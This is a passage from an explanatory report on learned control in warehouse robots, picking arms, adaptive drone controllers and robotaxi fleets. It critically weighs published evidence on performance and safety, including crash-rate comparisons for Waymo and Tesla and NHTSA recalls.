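| Prioritised planning, random orders | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| Prioritised planning, learned orders | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |

The learned orders perform best in three of the four columns. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style floor, priority-based search does better. It explores many partial orders to find a good one, and with 120 robots it runs out of time.

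Zheng and colleagues report that learned orders raise throughput by 25% on average over random ones. The advantage of learned orders is smaller if an operator chooses the best fleet size and planning distance for each method. At those settings, learned orders completed 3,364 tasks on the Amazon-style floor, against 3,170 for random orders, a gain of 6%. On the Symbotic-style floor they completed 1,740, against 1,666 for priority-based search, a gain of 4%. The 25% average includes many runs on floors with too many robots. On the Symbotic-style floor in the table, 120 robots with learned orders complete about 1,360 tasks, fewer than the 1,470 that 80 robots complete.

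With 120 robots crowding the Symbotic-style floor, the order the planner selected left at least one robot without a valid path in 97% of planning steps, so the repair rule was involved almost every time. Throughput was still higher than with the other methods, but the design does not guarantee that a jam will clear.

An engineer can read the order to see which robot went first, but not why the network put it there. To look for a pattern, Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 orders at chosen moments in one simulated run. The network gave high priority to robots deep inside a jam. Robots at the edge then had to back away from their own goals, which opened a path for the rest. In another run, the team used random orders until a jam formed, then switched to the learned orders, and the jam cleared. Only the source of the orders changed, so this is decent evidence that the learned orders cleared the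 jam, though it comes from a single case.

The policy also beat random orders without retraining on all four floors that the team altered by lengthening the aisles or swapping the loading docks. It cannot handle a floor of a different size, because it learned a separate code for each location on the grid.

### DeepFleet's forecasts

These experiments took place almost entirely in simulation, on simple grids. By contrast, *DeepFleet* uses Amazon's recordings from hundreds of thousands of real robots to compare four ways of representing a warehouse floor to a network. The robot-centric model receives only the 30 robots, 100 objects and 100 locations nearest to one robot. The robot-floor model lets each robot draw on information about the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel. The graph-floor model represents locations as points connected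 by the moves robots can make, and passes information along those connections.

Amazon tested the one-minute forecasts on seven days of recordings from seven floors that it had kept out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
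| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The congestion error is relative to the true value. If other robots delayed a robot for 10% of its travel time, an error of 3.4% would mean a forecast of about 9.7% or 10.3%, while an error of 187% could mean a forecast of about 29%. In the image-floor model's predictions, robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next.

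The two models based on local interactions predicted positions best, despite being much smaller. Amazon concludes that giving every robot information about the whole floor wastes parameters. This is plausible, since a robot mostly reacts to its neighbours, but the models also differed in size and amount of training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design. The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action, and a rule in conventional code makes the robot wait if another has already reserved the space.

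Amazon claims that DeepFleet improves its fleet's travel time by 10%. A gain of that size is plausible given what Zheng and colleagues found in simulation, but the figure comes from the company that makes DeepFleet, and the paper's forecasting results can't confirm it. The tests measure errors in metres, seconds and predicted delay, and a model can predict a traffic jam accurately without helping to prevent it. The paper presents congestion forecasting and rerouting as uses that the models are meant to support. Checking the claim would take a trial on working warehouse floors that compares DeepFleet with a stated routing method at the same workload.

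### Picking arms

Picking arms face the perception problem that mobile robots mostly avoid. For example, an arm that stows products has to use camera images to find room in a half-full fabric bin. Even the best learned policies are much less reliable than people, but a warehouse can use an arm that fails fairly often, because most failures do little harm and are easy to detect. A scale or a camera can confirm within seconds whether an item has reached its destination. If it hasn't, the arm can try again or leave the item for a person. If attempts were independent, an arm that succeeds nine times in ten would succeed within three attempts 99.9% of the time. In practice, an item that has slipped once is likely to slip again, so people would have to handle more than one item in a thousand.

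Frequent, minor failures also make a learned controller easier to evaluate. Suppose an arm makes 600 attempts an hour and drops 2% of items, and an update might double that rate. With about 1,140 attempts for each version, or about two hours' work, a test at 95% confidence would detect the doubling four times out of five. Comparable evidence about road deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, so retraining weakens the safety evidence for a car far more than for an arm.

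The relevant attempts have to be varied, because a thousand attempts with ten products are mainly evidence about those ten. To show by the rule of three that an arm drops fewer than 1% of unfamiliar products, engineers would need to test it on about 300 different products, each new to the controller, without a single drop.

Arms can also learn from their own mistakes in a way that cars cannot. Training a policy on its own mistakes, as DAgger does, works best when a single wrong action does little harm. An arm's mistake usually means another attempt or a broken product, while a car's may cause a fatal crash. Engineers can therefore let a half-trained arm policy try doubtful grips and use the scale to label each attempt automatically as a success or a failure.

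Other warehouse failures are more harmful. People work near some of these machines, and injury rates in robotic warehouses are disputed. Robots can also damage far more than the item they carry, as a fire at an Ocado warehouse showed. The simple checks miss some errors even in ordinary picks. If a gripper cracks a bottle without dropping it, the scale records a success, and a policy trained on those records will learn to grip other bottles just as hard.

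## Flight experiments with drones that adapt in the air

A picking arm that drops an item can usually try again, but a drone that misjudges its thrust may hit the ground. The right thrust also keeps changing. Gusts push the drone off course, each parcel has a different weight, worn motors give less lift for the same command, and close to the ground a cushion of air beneath the rotors adds lift. Engineers describe the motion as

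mass × acceleration = weight + rotor thrust + *f*,

where *f* is every force that their model leaves out.

A simple controller reacts to *f* only after the drone has moved. If it adds 20 N of thrust for every metre the drone is too low, and its model omits a 0.5 kg parcel weighing 4.9 N, the drone will hover about 25 cm below its target. Most controllers also add up the error over time and raise the thrust until the error disappears, but that may take longer than a gust lasts. A controller that predicts *f* with a learned model can respond sooner.

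### Landing on a cushion of air

An older formula for the air cushion gives the thrust of a rotor of diameter *D* at height *z* as 1/(1 − (*D*/8*z*)²) times its thrust in open air. That is 7% more at a height of half a diameter and 33% more at a quarter. The formula assumes steady airflow, and engineers have to tune it for drones with several rotors. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to predict the force *f* from the drone's height, velocity, tilt and rotor commands. To collect training data, a pilot flew a 1.47 kg drone by hand for just under six minutes, much of it close to the ground, and the team calculated *f* from the recorded motion. In flight, a hand-written controller subtracts the predicted force from the force it requests from the rotors.

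The network's prediction depends on the rotor commands, which in turn depend on the prediction. The controller breaks this loop by giving the network the previous commands. If an error of 1 in the previous command changes the next command by 0.5, the error halves at each step and approaches zero. If it changes the next command by 1.5, the error grows at each step. The proof of stability therefore needs a limit on how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

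Shi and colleagues impose the limit with spectral normalization. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix, and each matrix has a maximum factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. During training, the team rescales the matrices so that the product of these factors equals a chosen limit. With five matrices and a limit of 32, for example, each matrix may stretch a difference by at most a factor of 2.

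They then prove that the drone converges to within a distance of

*ε* / (*Λ*(*K* − *Lρ*))

of its planned path. Here *ε* is the largest error in the predicted force, *Λ* and *K* are feedback gains, *L* is the limit on sharpness, and *ρ* bounds how much the commands change from one step to the next. With *ε* = 0.5 N, *Λ* = 2, *K* = 6 and *Lρ* = 1, the distance is 5 cm. A lower *L* shrinks this distance if *ε* stays the same, but a network that can't change sharply can't follow a force that does, so *ε* may rise. The proof assumes that *ε* has a bound. How large it is in conditions that nobody has flown in remains an empirical question.

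In ten take-offs and landings, the drone touched down when the controller included the network, but ended up 13 cm above the ground on average when the same controller ran without it. When the drone flew over the edge of a table, the network cut the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. Without a limit on how sharply the network's outputs could change, they could make the drone crash.

The network stays fixed during flight. For the table flights, the team trained a new network that also received the drone's horizontal position. This network learned where that table stood, so moving the table would mean collecting more data.

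### Twelve numbers that follow the wind

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the missing force into a part that engineers can learn before the flight and a part that the controller has to find in the air:

*f* ≈ *φ*(*x*) *a*(*w*).

The functions *φ* depend on the drone's own state *x*, meaning its velocity, tilt and rotor commands. The coefficients *a* depend on the wind *w*. As a simplified example, take a drone flying at speed *v* into a headwind *w*, with drag proportional to

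(*v* + *w*)² = *v*² × 1 + *v* × 2*w* + 1 × *w*².

The fixed functions are *v*², *v* and 1, and the coefficients are 1, 2*w* and *w*². If the wind rises from 5 to 8 m/s, the coefficients change from (1, 10, 25) to (1, 16, 64) and the functions stay the same. In Neural-Fly, a network supplies four functions, and each of the three directions of force has its own four coefficients. So 12 coefficients change in flight, while the network's roughly 6,900 parameters stay fixed.

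The team trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in six steady wind speeds of up to 6.1 m/s. A drone leans into the wind, so the network could have learned to infer the wind from the tilt, making the coefficients redundant. It would then have applied the wrong correction whenever the drone leaned for some other reason, just as the driving model in the earlier example relied on the brake light. To prevent this, the team trained a second network to predict the wind speed from the output of *φ*, and penalised *φ* whenever the prediction was accurate.

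In flight, three terms adjust the coefficients. One reduces the error in the predicted force, another reduces the error in the drone's path, and the last, −*λa*, pulls every coefficient towards zero. The pull prevents the endless drift that makes some adaptive controllers unstable, but it also makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. Suppose a coefficient should be 5, the prediction term closes the gap at a rate of 9 per second, and *λ* is 1 per second. Without the path term, the estimate settles where 9 × (5 − *a*) = *a*, which gives *a* = 4.5.

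O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a bound. The bound grows with this pull, the network's error, sensor noise and how fast the wind changes. Like many such proofs, their proof assumes the drone delivers the requested force instantly, but the team measured delays of 15 to 30 ms in the software and communications alone.

The 2.6 kg drone flew six laps of a figure-eight in a wind tunnel with each controller. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. The two strongest steady winds and the varying wind were all beyond the training range.

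| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with error added up over time | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, which estimates *f* from measured acceleration | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with constants in place of the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
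| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement over the conventional controller comes from adapting quickly, which INDI does without learning. The version with constants uses the same rule for adjusting the coefficients, so it is the fairest baseline for measuring what the network adds. Compared with that version, the network cuts the error by 22% in the strongest wind and by 43% in the varying wind. Outdoors, with GPS instead of motion-capture cameras, the error was 7.5 cm in wind of up to 4.9 m/s, about double the error in a similar wind indoors.

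An engineer can read part of what Neural-Fly is doing, because the product of *φ* and *a* is a force in newtons, which software can log or cap. The 12 coefficients are harder to interpret. In the drag example, halving the middle coefficient gives the wind speed, but Neural-Fly's coefficients don't have individual meanings like that. When the team plotted the coefficients from the training flights on a two-dimensional map, similar wind speeds clustered together, with stronger winds towards one corner. An engineer might be able to recognise a strong wind from this pattern, but because the training flights varied only the wind, they don't establish that an engineer could distinguish a gust from a worn motor.

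### One network for many drones

Neural-Fly still relies mostly on conventional feedback control. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, replaced the whole controller with one network of 2,084 parameters. It receives the drone's position, orientation, velocity, rotation rate and latest motor commands, and sets all four motors directly. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory of 16 numbers from one step to the next. If the motors produce less acceleration than expected, the memory changes, and this changes the commands that follow while the parameters stay fixed.

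The team simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different masses, dimensions and motors, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher for each. This took about 34 hours on a laptop. A single student network then learned to fly all 1,000 through a method similar to DAgger, with the teachers as the experts. The student doesn't receive the drone's mass or motor strength, so it can match the teachers only by inferring what it needs from how the drone responds.

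The student then flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, without retraining. Its root-mean-square error on a 5.5-second figure-eight ranged from 17 to 29 cm. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, the error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a network trained for that drone alone and 23 and 25 cm for two other networks. The student can fly many drones, yet its error was only 2 cm larger than the best specialist's, or 4 cm larger counting horizontal error alone.

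Outdoors, a larger quadrotor flew in wind gusting to 10 m/s and hovered with 1.2 kg of water bottles attached. The team also replaced up to three of a drone's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, and the policy could still follow a path, although training had never included mismatched propellers. The mismatch roughly imitates uneven motor wear, which neither of the other two designs was tested on.

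Some of the drones bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity measurements by 10 to 30 ms, and concluded that the policy relies too heavily on velocity. They needed an experiment to learn this because the policy's memory contains no labelled estimate that an engineer could check.

The memory does contain usable information. The team fitted a simple linear formula, known as a probe, to predict a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the 16 numbers in the memory. The formula explained about 95% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.2 on ratios of up to 5. However, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, and only changing the memory directly would show whether the network uses this estimate to control the motors.

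### Comparing the three designs

| | Neural Lander | Neural-Fly | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned part | Prediction of the missing force | Prediction of the missing force | The whole controller |
| What adapts in flight | Nothing learned | 12 coefficients | 16 memory values |
| Error | 2.7 cm in height, over a table edge | 3.2–9.4 cm, root mean square | 17–29 cm, root mean square, on the faster figure-eight |
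| Conditions | One drone near the ground or a table | One drone in wind of up to 12.1 m/s | Ten drones, added weight, gusts, mixed propellers |
| Proof of stability | Yes, if the prediction error is bounded | Yes, if noise and changes in the wind are also bounded | None |
| What a person can read | The predicted force | The predicted force and, roughly, the wind | Thrust-to-weight ratio, through a separate probe |

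The errors in this table can't be compared directly because the drones flew different paths at different speeds, so the table doesn't establish that RAPTOR gave up accuracy, proof and readability in return for range. Neural-Fly's controller also uses the planned acceleration, while RAPTOR's policy receives no information about where the path goes next, which Eschmann and colleagues believe is its main weakness on fast paths. Neural-Fly may also have more range than its tests covered, since it worked well with a network trained on another drone. Finding out whether there is a trade-off would require flying both designs on the same drones, with the same paths and loads.

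Low tracking error also doesn't guarantee reliability. A drone can stay within 5 cm of its path on average and still crash once in a thousand flights. Even if all ten of Neural Lander's test landings went perfectly, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Neural-Fly's tests were also short, with six laps in each wind condition taking a total of 38 seconds. The proofs partly make up for this limited testing, but they only cover tracking. A drone that follows its path perfectly can still hit a wire that the planner missed.

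### Unfamiliar scenery

A drone that navigates by camera also has to cope with places that look unlike its training images. In 2023, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues tested liquid neural networks on this problem in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. In a liquid network, each neuron's activity changes at a rate that depends on the input. As in RAPTOR, the parameters stay fixed during flight and only the internal state changes. The team trained policies on human demonstrations of flying to a target, then changed the surroundings. MIT EECS's *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* reports that the tests included forests, urban landscapes and images with added noise, rotation or blocked views, and that the liquid networks beat many of their rivals.

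In Robohub's *drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, Hasani is more cautious about the results. He describes the tests as "controlled and straightforward scenarios" and says that such drones need testing on harder problems before anyone can deploy them safely.

A follow-up, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), trained policies in simulation and flew them on a DJI M300, a commercial quadrotor. The liquid network in these policies has 34 neurons, and the conventional recurrent network it was compared with is about 25 times larger. The smaller network gives engineers less to examine, but it depends on a separate image network to turn the camera's pixels into features, so the policy as a whole is still hard to interpret. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) still lists stress tests in rapidly changing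 environments as future work.

### Flight tests in 2026

Several newer designs, like Neural-Fly, change only a small part of the model in flight. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) adjusts 100 parameters, about 1% of its network. With a payload that increased the drone's mass by 35%, adaptation reduced position error by 21% on a figure-eight and 26% on a circle. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) tested a Crazyflie in changing wind, with a payload of 20% of its mass, and on a path that passed 7 cm above a box. Its method had the lowest error in all three tests, but beat the next best by only 0.3 to 0.6 cm. The good adaptive methods now seem to perform similarly on small drones in a laboratory.

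Readability may be a better reason to choose between them. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs a learned controller with an explicit estimate of the disturbance, and its experiments compare that estimate with known physics. If a load adds 25% to the drone's mass, for example, the estimate should show a downward force equal to 25% of the drone's weight. In other tests, the load swung beneath the drone or was fixed to the end of one arm. This comparison is a stronger check than a probe, because the estimate is part of the design and the experimenters know the right answer.

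*Neural Barriers* (2026) goes further than Neural-Fly by retraining a network during the flight, and adds a control barrier function, which is meant to keep the drone inside a safe region. The 38 g drone flies in fan wind of 7.6 m/s and keeps up to the last 60 seconds of data for training. To keep the flight stable, training starts only after the drone has collected enough data, which takes about 4 seconds in one version and 20 in another. The drone flies without the learned correction until the first trained model is ready, so a more cautious start delays adaptation.

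Other teams have divided the work so that less depends on the network. In *GustPilot* (2026), a learned policy sets the target velocity and a conventional INDI controller tracks it. During training, the policy earned higher rewards with INDI than with a simpler controller, probably because it didn't have to learn both to navigate and to reject gusts.

*REFLEX* (2026) studies how a drone can recover after a collision. RAPTOR and similar policies use estimates of position and velocity, both of which a hard knock can corrupt. REFLEX's policy steadies the drone without using either. It commands total thrust and rotation rates, and conventional code controls the individual rotors. *REFLEX* cites comparisons in which policies of this kind transferred more reliably from simulation to real drones than policies that commanded the rotors directly.

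### From research quadrotors to delivery fleets

Most of these drones flew indoors, where cameras on the walls measured their positions far more accurately than GPS can. Many weigh about as much as a golf ball, and fans supplied the wind. A delivery drone has to fly for years through rain, dust and turbulence around buildings, while its motors and sensors age. It may also have a different shape, such as Zipline's older aircraft with its 11-foot wing, which none of the quadrotor experiments cover. Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards* describes how Zipline lowers parcels on a line for home deliveries. This lets the aircraft stay well above the air cushion near the ground, but it has to manage a load hanging beneath it.

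Zipline's published material on learned software covers perception and avoidance. The company's website says that its aircraft avoid obstacles using Zipline software "trained with machine learning and informed by real-world data". The winged drone uses eight microphones to detect other aircraft. Zipline's Keenan Wyrobek told Popular Science, in *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*, that the system combines conventional signal processing with machine learning to locate sounds. NVIDIA's *Pie From the Sky* says that the drone carries one of its processors to help it detect aircraft and plot a path around them, but doesn't say whether a learned model or conventional code chooses that path. A Zipline job advertisement, *Autonomy Perception CV/ML SWE*, seeks machine-learning engineers to detect and track aircraft and obstacles, which suggests that the company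 is working on this but doesn't show what software its fleet runs.

None of these statements mentions or rules out a learned component in thrust control or stabilization, and none covers Wing's or Amazon's drones.

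## Safety and performance statistics from deployed fleets

A deployed fleet's record is the most direct evidence of reliability, but it covers the whole service, not just the learned controller. A robotaxi's crash rate also depends on its maps, its remote staff, the streets where the company lets it drive, and the layer that checks its planned movements.

### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas.

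| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's count and treat the figures for human drivers as exact.

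The claimed 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes, and a fourth would have made it 93%. Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication, so the count may rise. The claimed reduction was 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million. With so few crashes, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

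The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of total mileage in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate, because people nationwide fail to report an estimated 32% of them to the police, though this share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two rows for under-reporting, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer there than they are.

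### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. The latest figures apply the same method to more data. Anyone can download the list of crashes and match each one to the report Waymo filed with NHTSA.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), separately compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that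 of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68–89%).

The two studies reach similar overall conclusions, but their human benchmarks can differ greatly. In Phoenix, IIHS's benchmark is 1.33 human injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's is 1.95. The correction for under-reporting explains almost all of that difference. In San Francisco the figures are 1.27 and 6.71, and the correction accounts for only a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, since IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets its cars use. Waymo's benchmark is the fairer comparison for its routes, but its claimed 90% reduction in San Francisco is sensitive to how well the weighting works. IIHS's figures for the city imply a 76% reduction, based on only five Waymo crashes.

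Insurance claims data do not depend on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with human drivers in the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

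All these rates depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. IIHS studied only Waymo's crash rate because other companies published little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to report it.

Driverless crashes also injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, nobody was in the Waymo car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often they cause injury. In that comparison, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. Replacing an occupied car with an empty one benefits public safety, but it isn't evidence of better driving. IIHS's 68% figure is less affected because it includes crashes without injuries.

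### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is much shorter. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla reported 3.1 million miles without a safety employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026. It reported no injuries, and estimated that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. The two numbers do not count the same kind of crash. If they did, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gap. Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and somebody went to hospital. A similar rule would remove most of Waymo's crashes, since IIHS judged that the Waymo car struck the other party in only 11 of the 64.

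AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) counts 43 federal crash reports about Tesla's robotaxis, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph. Dividing 43 by 3.1 million miles would give a meaningless rate, because the reports include cars with a safety monitor aboard and the mileage excludes them. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving.

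Crashes of Tesla's test cars with a human at the wheel are listed in a different federal file. It includes crashes in September 2026 involving four Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, one of them at 53 mph. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot determine who was at fault because Tesla withheld the crash descriptions as confidential.

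Electrek had earlier used mileage and federal crash reports to estimate one crash per 62,500 miles for Tesla and one per 98,600 for Waymo. Tesla's figure was based on only four crashes in 250,000 miles, so its true rate could be anywhere from one per 24,000 miles to one per 229,000, and the comparison could not show whether the two fleets' crash rates differed. Many of Waymo's reports also dated from before June 2025, when NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. Comparing either estimate with police-reported human crashes would be even less valid because the federal reports include very minor collisions. In 41% of those Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

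### Delivery drones

Calculating an accident rate for drones requires the number of accidents and the number of flights or hours flown, for the same operator and period. Total deliveries are a poor substitute because a delivery still counts if the drone crashes on the way back. Miles flown are also a flawed measure because they don't show how much of the flying was near the ground, where a drone has less time to recover from an error. Operators would also have to agree on what counts as an accident, since an operator that reports only injuries will appear safer than one that reports every forced landing.

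Outsiders can compare the incident rates of Zipline, Wing and Amazon only if each company publishes how many incidents and flights it has had, using the same definitions. By the rule of three, even a million flights without an injury would show only, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate is below about three per million flights.

### Injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Warehouse statistics measure harm to workers, but most of that harm doesn't come from a robot choosing a bad movement. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran in the journal *ILR Review*. They compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, partly using records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. If both changes applied to the same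 warehouse, total injuries would rise unless more than about two thirds of them had originally been severe.

Burtch and colleagues found evidence that faster work contributed to the rise in non-severe injuries, such as strains and repetitive-motion injuries. In online comments, workers described lighter physical work but picking targets two or three times as high as at conventional sites. Nobody has verified these comments independently, but they fit the statistics. A robot that brings shelves to a worker removes heavy lifting and walking, and allows the employer to demand more picks per hour. This would happen whether engineers wrote the robot's route planner by hand or trained it on data, so the study is evidence about automation and work pace, not learned controllers. It also predates DeepFleet, whose claimed benefit is shorter travel time.

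Newer figures don't isolate the effect of robots either. Amazon says its worldwide rate of recordable incidents improved by 43% from 2019 to 2025, but that figure combines robotic and conventional sites. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated from regulatory data that serious injury rates at Amazon's US warehouses in 2024 were nearly double those elsewhere in the industry. Testing the effect of a learned controller would require injury records from similar sites with the same robots and picking targets but different control software.

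### A good average with a repeated failure

A fleet can have a good safety record per mile even if it repeatedly fails at closed roads. Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles and comes to a closed lane once every 100,000 miles, or 1,000 times. It drives into 200 of these lanes, and one in 100 of these errors injures somebody, which makes two injury crashes. The fleet has another 67 injury crashes from all other causes, for a total of 69.

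The fleet's cars fail at one lane closure in five, but this barely changes its injury crash total. The fleet has 69 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 377 that human drivers would have over the same distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. If its cars never entered a closed lane, it would have 67, which is also 82% fewer. Chance alone typically moves a total of this size by about eight, so analysts could not detect a difference of two.

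If the service expanded to roads where closures are ten times as common, the same failure rate would cause 20 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the reduction would fall to 77%. To find the problem before that, analysts would have to divide the number of wrong entries by the number of closures, and crash reports contain neither number.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, as it had already paused freeway driving in May over the same kind of problem. The cars on Route 101 hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't raise Waymo's injury rate. Scripps News cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds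 of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, such as running red lights and ignoring emergency closures. The analysis identifies recurring problems, but it can't give a failure rate without the number of red lights and closures the cars handled correctly.

### New software, new cities and freeways

The operator of a large fleet can now check some effects of an update fairly quickly. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or 17 million a month. At its overall rate, a month of driving produces about 11 injury crashes. If a new version doubled that rate, the increase would probably stand out within a month of use across the fleet. Frequent retraining therefore conflicts less with demonstrating reliability, at least for common kinds of crash. Serious-injury crashes occur once per 90 million miles, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years.

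Waymo's record across cities is good evidence that the company can adapt its driving system to new places through preparation, testing and retraining. Its injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. These rates combine many versions of the software, and Waymo chose when to enter each city, so they don't measure how an unchanged model would cope in a new place. None of these cities gets appreciable snow.

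A fleet's safety is hardest to judge in its first months in a city. IIHS found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers in Austin, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparisons in September 2025 because it had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious-injury crash, and Waymo lists this as a 100% reduction in such crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. The evidence is much stronger for crashes causing injuries of any severity, since Waymo had seven against an expected 56. Waymo's comparison covers five areas, and by November the company was operating in 13.

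Waymo's published comparison provides no evidence that its vehicles adapt to freeways, because the human benchmark covers only surface streets. The construction-zone incidents are better evidence and suggest that good driving in cities did not carry over to closures at freeway speed.

### Why the cars behave as they do

Fleet statistics can reveal a pattern of behaviour without explaining it. Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that files federal reports. When two vehicles travelling in the same direction sideswiped each other, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. Two explanations fit these figures, and they call for different fixes. The cars may wait patiently while careless drivers scrape past them, or they may hesitate in places where nobody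 expects a vehicle to stop.

Companies write the descriptions attached to crash reports, so these may not reliably explain what happened. Jang used a language model to work out from the descriptions which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car did the striking in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions.

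## Recalls and accident reports

Outsiders depend mostly on reports from companies and investigators to learn why a machine repeats a mistake and whether a repair worked. A US manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must describe the defect and the remedy in a filing to NHTSA. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which the company installs on its own cars. Because the company writes the filing itself, the filing is better evidence of what engineers changed than of whether the change was enough.

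### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street while children were getting off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, past the extended arm. After a media report of the incident, NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

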